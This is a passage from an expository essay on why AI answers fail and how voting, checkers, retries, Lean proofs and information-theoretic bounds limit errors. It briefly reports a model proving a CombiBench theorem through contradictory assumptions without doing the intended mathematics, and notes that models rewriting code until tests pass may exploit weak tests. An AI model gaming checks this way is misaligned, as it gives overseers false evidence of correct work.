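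Testing could easily miss these steps, just as it could miss a rare weakness in a Go program. Meyerson and colleagues tested their model on 10,000 random steps before the full run. About nine times in ten, a sample of that size would include none of the bad steps.

Bay and Yearick (2026) describe a general limit on voting in *When More Sampling Hurts*. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Accuracy over a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions on which the most common answer is right, which they call the *modal ceiling*. Adding more attempts does not remove the errors on the remaining questions.

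In existing records, a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, had answered 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting over about 64 attempts raised this to 45%, and more attempts hardly changed it. Yet on 88% of the problems, at least one of the 256 answers was right.

Voting did better here than the yes-or-no case would suggest. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but its wrong answers were often scattered, so the right answer could win with less than half the votes. Multiple-choice questions have fewer wrong answers to split the vote. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting among 64 answers, compared with taking a single answer, lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested. Neither agreement among a few answers nor the model's uncertainty about each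 token reliably predicted which problems voting would help with.

Larger models that reason at length can reach higher accuracy, but their errors may be more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. With reasoning on, agreement among a model's answers is therefore weaker evidence that they are right. The practical effect was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which the choice among answers mattered. Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

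### Different models, same mistakes

A vote among different models might avoid the problem, since the wrong answer each gives most often may differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two collections of multiple-choice results. In one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. In the other, which covered 349 models and mostly had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

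Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Errors in the answer key also inflate the figures, since two models that both give the true answer are then counted as sharing a mistake. But neither point makes voting safer when models actually share a mistake.

More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for company and size. Later tests fit this pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *SLMJury* (2026) used small models to judge whether answers were correct, and its best panel of three beat its best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

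Forecasting gives a rough comparison with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A standard formula, which *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies to language models, converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent opinions:

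effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Adding more forecasters never raises the effective number above 1/ρ. The formula is exact for averages of equally noisy forecasts, but only a rough guide for votes.

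For votes on yes-or-no questions, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives an error floor. Imagine that each model has a score on each question and errs when the score falls below a cutoff. Part of the score is common to all the models, because some questions are harder for everyone, and the rest is particular to each model. Both parts follow bell curves, and ρ now stands for the share of the variance that comes from the common part. If every model has error rate e, the majority of infinitely many models has the error rate

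error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For models that are each wrong 10% of the time, the floor is as follows.

| Common share of the variance (ρ) | Error rate of an unlimited vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% |
| 0.8 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 10% |

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) estimated ρ at 0.78 for 67 models on competition mathematics, which is near the bottom of this table. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), while the bell-curve account predicts about 2%. Seventeen is a small number, and a wrong answer key would look the same as a shared failure. But if the count is right, no method that picks one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%.

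Measuring how often pairs of models err together cannot reveal this limit. Suppose three models take two exams, each with four equally common kinds of question, and each model gets half the questions wrong on both. On exam A, all three models get one kind right, and a different pair fails on each of the other three kinds. On exam B, all three models fail on one kind, and a different single model fails on each of the others. On both exams, any two models fail together on a quarter of the questions, as they would if their errors were independent. But all three fail together on none of exam A and on a quarter of exam B.

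The format of the questions also affects how often every model fails on the same one. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. After removing the options and asking the models to write their own answers, Chen found 10 questions out of 79 that every model got wrong. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck.

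### Making errors less alike

Using models from different companies helps a little. On a mix of fairly easy tests, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. If one family supplies most of the voters, the mistakes those models share can decide the result. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, therefore proposes giving each family a single vote.

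Mixing different models can also lower accuracy by bringing in weaker voters. Chen tried every group of three from 15 models, and on the harder test the vote scored an average of 10 percentage points lower than the group's best member. When the models were of similar quality, a mixed group of three beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points, although the gain on competition mathematics was smaller and not statistically significant.

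Another approach is to keep one model and vary its instructions. *Model Capability Dominates* tested this in a mathematics competition by giving voters different instructions, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. Varying the instructions did not improve the results. *DIANOIA* reports more success with roles such as "Skeptic" and "Explorer", and a slight tendency for one role to succeed where another failed. But that system also ran the code it produced and used the results to choose among answers, so its success cannot be attributed to the roles alone.

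When the vote is wrong, at least one model may still have the right answer. For 98.4% of the questions in the test of Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right, about 14 percentage points more than the vote. Recovering the answers that the vote missed requires a way to recognise when a minority of the models is right.

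## Reducing errors by checking

A checker that can recognise a right answer, however rarely it comes up, can select one that a vote would miss. This works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

Factoring is the standard example of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. To find two whole numbers whose product is 8,051, one could divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two primes of several hundred digits each takes a computer a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method can recover them from the product on ordinary computers in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. A program that often guesses the wrong factors can therefore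 still be reliable if it multiplies every guess and discards the failures.

For other problems, the gap in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it is smaller or absent. The obvious way to check the total of a long column of figures is to add it up again. It is easy to confirm that a delivery route is shorter than 100 miles, but much harder to confirm that no other route is shorter. Panko's proofreaders and code inspectors missed many errors because reading through work, unlike multiplying two factors, is not a definite test.

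Proofs in research mathematics can also be hard to check. In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a research-level challenge for AI systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says correctness in these problems "is hard to establish without expert review". Scientific American reported that experts almost immediately began to question some proposed solutions that had looked credible, and that proper checking would take days.

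### What retries can achieve

Suppose a checker makes no mistakes, and a model keeps trying until an answer passes. If each attempt is independent and has probability p of being right, the chance that R attempts include no right answer is

(1 − p)^R

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that all of them fail is 35% after ten attempts and 0.5% after 50. With more attempts, the chance that all fail approaches zero as long as each has some chance of being right. Checking therefore doesn't require the right answer to be the most common one, as voting does. But if each attempt has no chance of being right, they all fail.

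Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, use this formula to describe an error floor. Over a set of problems, the failure rate falls towards the share of problems on which p is zero. If F is that share, and every other problem has the same chance ε of defeating a single attempt, then

failure rate after R attempts = F + (1 − F) × ε^R

With F = 5% and ε = 50%, the failure rate is 52.5% after one attempt, 8% after five and 5.1% after ten, and it never falls below 5%.

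In a test of retries, eight reasoning models attempted addition and multiplication problems in base 10 and in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. Each model tried each problem 32 times. Every base-10 addition problem had at least one right answer among the 32 attempts, but on average 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems had none.

First-attempt accuracy was a poor guide to what retries would achieve. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest model solved 8% of the problems in one attempt and 98% within 32. The same model never succeeded at multiplying numbers of seven or more digits in base 7. Even 32 failures do not prove that the chance of success is zero, since a model with a 1% chance would fail 32 times in a row about 72% of the time.

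Checking after each step, where possible, also saves work. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each step right half the time. It completes the whole task without error once in 1,024 tries on average. If a perfect checker examines each step and the model repeats only the steps that fail, the task takes an average of 20 step attempts.

### A checker's two kinds of error

Real checkers accept some wrong answers (*false acceptances*) and reject some right ones (*false rejections*). Suppose a model is right on 20% of attempts, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has an 18% chance (0.2 × 0.9) of producing a right answer that passes and a 4% chance (0.8 × 0.05) of producing a wrong one that passes. Of the answers that pass, about 18% (4/22) are therefore wrong.

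More retries do not reduce this 18% error rate. They make it more likely that some answer passes, but Liu and colleagues show that the error rate among accepted answers depends only on the model and the checker. The table gives this rate for other cases, again assuming that the checker accepts 90% of right answers.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Wrong among accepted, if the checker passes 5% of wrong answers | Wrong among accepted, if it passes 0.1% |
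|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 51% | 2% |
| 1% | 85% | 10% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

A given checker is less trustworthy on harder problems. If the model can't solve a problem, each retry gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong answer. With a false acceptance rate of 5% and independent errors, the chance that a wrong answer passes within 50 attempts is 92%. A system that stopped after a few rejections and answered "I don't know" would make fewer errors.

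False rejections waste attempts and also raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker in the first example accepted only 45% of right answers, that share would rise from 18% to 31%.

In a long task, even a few false acceptances can be too many. Liu and colleagues consider N steps with up to R attempts at each. If ρ is the chance that the checker rejects an attempt, and α is the share of accepted results that are wrong, the chance of completing every step correctly is at least

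[(1 − ρ^R) × (1 − α)]^N

In one example, a model must complete 100 steps and may try each one up to 12 times. The checker rejects half of all attempts, and 0.02% of the results it accepts are wrong. The chance of success is above 95%, and the task takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. If 1% of accepted results were wrong, the formula would give only about 36%, and unlimited retries would raise that to 37%. A guaranteed 95% chance of success over 100 steps requires that fewer than about 0.05% of accepted results be wrong, unless later steps can repair an error.

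### Models checking their own answers

The easiest checker to use is the model that produced the answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. The models struggled, and sometimes their accuracy fell. When most answers are already right, a review can lower accuracy even if it fixes a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoils of the right ones. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a review that fixes 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones will fix 6 and spoil 8, leaving 78 right.

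Later work found that models sometimes fail to correct errors they can recognise. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found that models often corrected an error in a user's message but not the same error in their own output. Tsui calls this the *self-correction blind spot*. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives the average blind-spot rate as 64.5% across 14 open-source models. Tsui found lower rates for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (52.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (41.4%).

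Adding the word "Wait" after the model's output reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training in which the models saw few examples of self-correction, so they rarely produced the words that usually introduce one. This explanation applies only to errors that a model can recognise, and no prompt will help with the others.

The blind spot is not universal. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning and found that a range of open-weight models, including some without special training in long reasoning, often corrected them. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning strengthens an ability the models already have.

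More recent reasoning models can still miss serious errors when they review a proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors. OSVerify, a system that uses language models to referee papers, then found one while running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

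If each round had an independent 30% chance of finding the error, all twelve would have missed it only about 1.4% of the time. The misses were probably correlated, or the error was very hard to find just by asking a model to look for it. The case also suggests that how a check is organised can matter more than which model does it. But one success doesn't show how many errors OSVerify misses.

### Calculators and program tests

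A checker outside the model is less likely to repeat the model's mistakes. A calculator is enough to check arithmetic, and would reveal that GPT-5.2's answer to 127 × 82 was wrong. But a calculator cannot check whether the model should have multiplied those numbers. Likewise, the spreadsheet programs in Panko's experiments did the arithmetic correctly even when people had entered the wrong formula.

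Running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right ones can catch some errors in logic. Unlike a vote, this works even if correct programs look completely different from one another. But a tester can usually try only a tiny share of possible inputs. For example, a program that counts every year divisible by four as a leap year passes a test on every year from 1901 to 2099 but gets 2100 wrong, because most century years are not leap years.

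A test can also check the wrong property. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list, and tests only whether the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list will pass. The tester also has to check that the output contains the same items as the input. A language model that keeps rewriting its program until the tests pass may find gaps like this, much as a trained opponent found KataGo's weakness.

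### What a formal proof checker guarantees

A *formal proof* can cover infinitely many cases. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes both the statement and its proof in a precise notation. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Language models and other programs can help write the proof, but their mistakes cannot make a false step valid, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

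If Lean's kernel works correctly, its false acceptance rate is zero. A model can submit a million bad proofs of a false statement, and none will pass unless the axioms contradict one another. However, Lean can't check a correct proof written in ordinary language until someone has translated it into Lean's language, or *formalised* it.

Checking a proof in Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but users still have to decide whether the axioms suit their purpose. For example, most mathematicians accept the axiom of choice, which they can use to prove that an object exists without giving a way to construct it. Such a proof may not help an engineer who needs to compute the object. Lean also lets authors add their own axioms, and a false one could make every later theorem worthless. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, so readers can at least look for additions.

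The kernel is software and could contain a bug, and the computer running it could suffer what Turing called an error of functioning. Repeating the check works well against both. A second kernel written by other people is less likely to have the same bug, and a random hardware fault will almost never recur at the same place on another machine. A small kernel helps because people can read all of it and rewrite it independently.

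The kernel also does not check the written argument that people read. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) points out that Lean accepts any valid proof of a statement, whether or not it follows the original steps. The written proof may therefore contain a serious error even when the theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound.

That difference matters for OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and that formalisation and verification took another 17. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that parts of the Lean code prove less than the written paper claims. In Lemma 8.6, for example, the Lean version appears to require stronger conditions,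 so it covers fewer cases. This means the Lean proof is not evidence for the lemma as the paper states it, but it does not show that the main theorem is false.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The most common gap in the guarantee is that the formal statement may not match what its author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example using the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as all the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends) has a highest point. A correct version in Lean must include the condition that the set is not empty. Without that condition, the statement is false, because an empty set contains no points. If someone reverses the order of two phrases, the statement becomes "for every point, some point is at least as high", which is true of any function, since each point is as high as itself. Lean accepts all three versions as well-formed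 statements, and it will accept a proof of the trivial one.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) documents a case in which a model exploited a mistake of this kind. The original problem, from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, concerns an endless sequence of the letters a and b that repeats with some *minimal period*, the shortest distance after which the pattern starts again. An early version of CombiBench, a set of test problems for AI systems, expressed this by requiring that the sequence not repeat at any shorter distance. But the Lean code counted zero as a shorter distance, and every sequence matches itself when shifted by zero places.

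The assumptions therefore contradicted each other. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the model proved the theorem by deriving one, without doing any of the intended mathematics. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because no sequence could satisfy the assumptions as written and the theorem therefore had no counterexample. The maintainers have since corrected the problem.

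Retries make mistakes in the formal statement more dangerous. If a hard problem has an easy but unintended solution, a model that tries repeatedly will probably find that solution first. The kernel's perfect record at checking proofs does not help, because the error occurred when someone approved the statement.

Researchers can catch some of these mistakes automatically. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict one another. The researchers added this test after an earlier check missed two incompatible assumptions in a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. That check translated the Lean code back into ordinary language, and the translation had looked faithful. The new test catches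 contradictions, but not consistent statements that are too weak.

Careful people often make these mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from a leading journal, which researchers translated into Lean by hand and then reviewed. When they had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol check the translations, the models found errors in 11 of them, or 22%. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers fixed the errors before releasing the dataset, and nobody has found another mistranslation since. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 statements in October 2026 and had received 511 corrections for mistranslation.

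These figures are encouraging about language models as checkers, even though such models missed the error in the Manin proof. A short statement is also much easier to review than a long proof, and with Lean, people can focus on the statement and its definitions and leave the proof to the kernel.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has released mathematical results with different amounts of checking. In August 2026, it published solutions to ten open problems. Quartz (2026) reports that none of the ten Lean versions contained "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says it takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

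The release of 6 October 2026 was much larger and less uniform, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results without them might contain errors.

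The other 58% need more scrutiny because even reviewers who rarely accept a wrong proof can accept many when most of the proofs are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the model solved 350 of the 4,000 problems and produced a wrong but plausible proof for each of the rest. If reviewers accepted every right proof and just 1% of the wrong ones, they would accept about 37 wrong proofs, or nearly 10% of all the proofs they accepted. A Lean proof removes most of this risk, leaving mainly the chance that the formal statement is wrong.

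Errors appeared within a day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated its central argument and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty argument, because the step after the sign error doesn't follow.

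The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about results without Lean proofs. Specialists may find few formal proofs in their own field. For example, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant, but only one of the seven had been verified in Lean.

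A family of manuscripts labeled as having Lean code may not have a Lean proof of its main result. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an outside survey of the release, lists one family of nine manuscripts in which Lean covered supporting results from four. It also lists a family whose Lean code was not run for the survey.

In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) later compiled the code of 96 projects from OpenAI's library of formal mathematics to study their structure. This partly repeated Lean's checks independently, but it did not test whether the formal statements matched the manuscripts.

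*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify checked the written proofs in eleven OpenAI preprints claiming progress on central problems and found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but all eleven main conclusions survived revision. Eleven papers are too few to show that such conclusions are reliable. Even if they were a random sample, as many as 24% of similar conclusions could still be wrong.

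## Errors from missing information and rare facts

Repeating and checking the reasoning cannot help when the information does not determine the answer. Suppose a forecaster knows only that it rains on 70% of days like today. The best prediction is rain, and it will be wrong 30% of the time. Other forecasters with the same data can do no better in the long run, so a vote among them would not lower the error rate.

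Statisticians call the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve with the available information the *Bayes error*. To achieve it, a reasoner gives the most probable answer every time, so

Bayes error = average of (1 − probability of the most likely answer)

If morning conditions imply a 70% chance of rain on half of all days and a 90% chance on the other half, the Bayes error is the average of 30% and 10%, or 20%.

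This limit applies equally to people and machines when they have the same information, but often they don't. A doctor who examines a patient may make fewer errors than a model that reads only the notes, even if the model reasons just as well. The limit also applies only to someone who must commit to an answer. A forecaster who reports "a 70% chance of rain" isn't wrong if the day stays dry, and one who makes predictions only on mornings with a 90% chance of rain will be wrong on 10% of them.

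A model can also fail to use information that is in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues give the example of *trigram models*, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether to continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If half of the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", the model will be wrong at least half the time. Given the whole sentence, the Bayes error on this task is zero.

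### The reliability ceiling

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) proposes a related limit for tasks where the answer is text. The limit uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely answers has two.

Let X be the prompt and Y the target answer. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone reads the prompt, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between them, I(X;Y), is the *mutual information*, or how much the prompt reveals about the answer. The *reliability ceiling* is the share of the original uncertainty that the prompt removes:

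R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

The ceiling ranges from 0, where the prompt provides no information about the answer, to 1, where the prompt completely determines it.

Majumdar proves that a model's output can contain at most a share R* of the information about the target answer Y. The model turns the prompt into an internal representation and then into text. Each step can lose information about Y but cannot add any, so the limit holds for models of any size or design.

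The gap below a perfect score has two parts:

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

The first part, δ_r, is the *resolvable gap*, which comes from missing information that someone could supply, such as a document or the user's preferences. If a user asks when "the library" closes without naming it, asking which library they mean can resolve the gap. The second part, δ_u, is the *subjective gap*, which comes from matters of taste or culture that have no fixed value. Majumdar finds neither gap in arithmetic and formal proofs, only a resolvable gap in factual questions and medical diagnosis, and a subjective gap in creative writing and open-ended advice. A second theorem shows that added context, such as search results or worked examples, can raise the ceiling by at most δ_r.

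### Information is not accuracy

R* can be very different from the best possible accuracy. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and each morning's data indicate either a 70% or a 30% chance of rain. The data reduce the uncertainty from one bit to 0.88 bits, so R* is only about 12%, although a forecaster using them can be right on 70% of days.

A model that answers every yes-or-no question wrongly would get a perfect score on Majumdar's measure, because anyone who knew it was always wrong could work out the right answers. Both limits allow perfection in the same cases, since R* is 1 exactly when a reasoner could match the target answer every time.

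The subjective gap is probably not a gap in correctness. Suppose the prompt is always "Name a prime number below 10" and the target is equally likely to be 2, 3, 5 or 7. The prompt doesn't reveal which prime is the target, so R* is 0. But a model that always answers 7 never makes an error. It would be marked wrong only if the grader accepted only one particular prime.

Majumdar accepts this point for computer code, where the ceiling is 1 if any program that meets the specification counts as right. The same adjustment would remove much of the gap for poems, since many poems can be good responses to one prompt. If the standard is a particular reader's taste, asking that reader could resolve the gap, and without any standard no answer is wrong. The subjective gap is therefore better understood as a limit on predicting which acceptable answer a person would give.

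True chance differs from missing information because more context cannot remove the uncertainty. If tomorrow's weather depends partly on events that are not yet determined, no information available today can settle whether it will rain, but a prediction of rain will still turn out right or wrong.

Majumdar looks for evidence of these ceilings in public tests on which the leading models score nearly the same, a sign that progress has stalled. Among these tests, the best scores are almost perfect in mathematics but well below the maximum on most writing tests. Majumdar takes the lower writing scores as a sign that the models lack context that nobody can supply. But graders who rarely give full marks, or models that don't yet write well, would produce the same pattern.

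Developers train models to reduce their *loss*, which measures how little probability a model gave to the text that actually followed. The remaining uncertainty, H(Y|X), also sets a minimum for this loss. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because writers could have chosen other words. A loss above zero is therefore not evidence that a model makes false statements.

### Why good predictors make false statements

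The Bayes error assumes a reasoner who makes perfect use of the information available. Language models can also make errors because they lack a fact. The question "When was Einstein born?" has one right answer, but a model without access to other sources can give it reliably only if the date was in its training text.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) shows how gaps in the training text lead to false statements. One of its examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making a good prediction, because people often write such sentences. But a program that makes up what a particular person ate last Tuesday will almost certainly be wrong. Good prediction therefore leads a base model to write plausible falsehoods.

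The argument applies only to *arbitrary* facts, such as what someone had for lunch, which nobody can work out from a rule. Models also make errors on *systematic* facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, but for other reasons.

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They showed that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, because a model that writes only valid statements has in effect separated them from the errors.

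To make the comparison exact, they imagine a test in which half of the examples are valid statements, as common as they are in the training text, and half are errors chosen at random. They then use the language model as a judge. If there are |E| possible errors, a statement passes when the model's probability of writing it is above 1/|E|. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is

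model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, which here means the difference between the share of training text that would pass and the share of the model's output that would pass.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways in which the judge can be wrong:

- **It passes an error.** Errors make up half of the test, so each one accounts for 1/(2|E|) of the examples. But the model writes this error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as large.
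- **It rejects a valid statement.** Suppose the rejected statements make up 20% of the training text, and so 10% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of its own output must also consist of statements that the judge would reject. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because the model writes each of them with a probability of 1/|E| or less. Almost all the rest must be errors.

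The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For example, there are 364 wrong dates for each person's birthday. Training also tends to make δ small. If too little of the model's output would pass, raising the probability of every passing statement by the same factor would reduce the loss, so training favours that change.

### Facts that appear only once

If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model cannot distinguish the right date from the other 364. The error rate on birthdays therefore depends on how many are missing, which nobody can count directly. Kalai and Vempala estimate that number with a method that Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

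Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the collection. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%, because 20 of the 100 would each have been a new species to someone who had caught only the other 99.

The *singleton rate* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

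The model might memorise every singleton and make its errors on birthdays that never appeared in the text. The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If a text mentions Einstein's birthday 80 times and 20 other people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 21 people are singletons. The bound assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often the text mentions them. If they ask more often about obscure people, the error rate will be higher.

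With N training examples, the full bound holds at least 99% of the time:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. The table shows the guaranteed error rate for a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) when the singleton rate is 20%.

| Birthday examples in training | Guaranteed error rate |
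|---|---|
| 1 million | 8% |
| 10 million | 15% |
| 100 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 19% |

The figure of "about 20%" is therefore guaranteed only for very large collections. But calibration doesn't require an error rate much higher than that. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses the others at random can be calibrated with an error rate close to the singleton rate.

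Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. If half of all questions about obscure people in the text are answered with "I don't know", a calibrated model will abstain on about half of those it cannot answer and guess on the rest.

The bound also leaves some errors unexplained. Country capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles should also have a low singleton rate, because authors and publishers list them in many places. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may not have enough capacity to store every title along with everything else it has learned.

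### Ways round the bound

The result in Kalai and Vempala's paper, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate," applies to models that are calibrated to their training text. Developers can train a model to behave differently, and Kalai and Vempala say their result does not make hallucination inevitable.

An assistant that answers "I don't know" whenever a birthday was missing from its training text avoids these errors. It is no longer calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it abstains more often than the text does. If 20% of birthday mentions concern people whose birthdays the model never saw, its miscalibration δ is about 20%, and the theorem's minimum error rate falls to zero. The assistant can still report its confidence accurately, because calibration here only means matching the text.

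Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent errors, because a model could be badly calibrated by writing even more false dates than expected. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that the deciding factor is the *innovation rate*, the share of a model's output that states something outside its training data. Suppose that 10% of a model's output consists of new statements, only one in 1,000 possible new statements is true, and the model has no evidence about which ones are true. Then on average, 9.99% of its output will be false, whether it is calibrated or not.

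Looking up an answer can supply the missing evidence. Kalai and Vempala recommend consulting a database of facts, even one built entirely from the training text, because a database can store a title exactly. A search engine can also find facts that were never in the training text, which closes part of Majumdar's resolvable gap. But the source may be wrong, and some facts, such as an unpublished birthday, aren't in any source.

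For this reason, Kalai and colleagues argue in a web article that models will never answer every question correctly, but can avoid hallucinations by leaving some questions unanswered.

### Objections to the assumptions

The original framework defines truth by what is in the training data. Das and Srivastava point out that if a model learns from Wikipedia, the framework counts everything in Wikipedia as fact and everything else as hallucination, including true statements that Wikipedia omits. They call the absence of prompts and the assumption that all training statements are true significant simplifications, but they expect the framework's conclusions to hold, or become stronger, in more realistic settings.

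The framework also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for what strangers ate for lunch but not for facts that follow from rules. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the framework's assumptions imply that new statements are likely to be false. But when a model adds two numbers nobody has added before, its answer is a new statement and can easily be right. The theorems with Lean proofs that OpenAI has published were also new statements. These examples are consistent with the bound, which covers only arbitrary facts and so doesn't limit a model's accuracy in mathematics.

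Many facts fall between the two extremes. An obituary might leave out a person's birthday but give their age and date of death, which narrows down the year of birth. Clues like this can bring the error rate below the singleton rate, but they remove the error only if they fully determine the answer.

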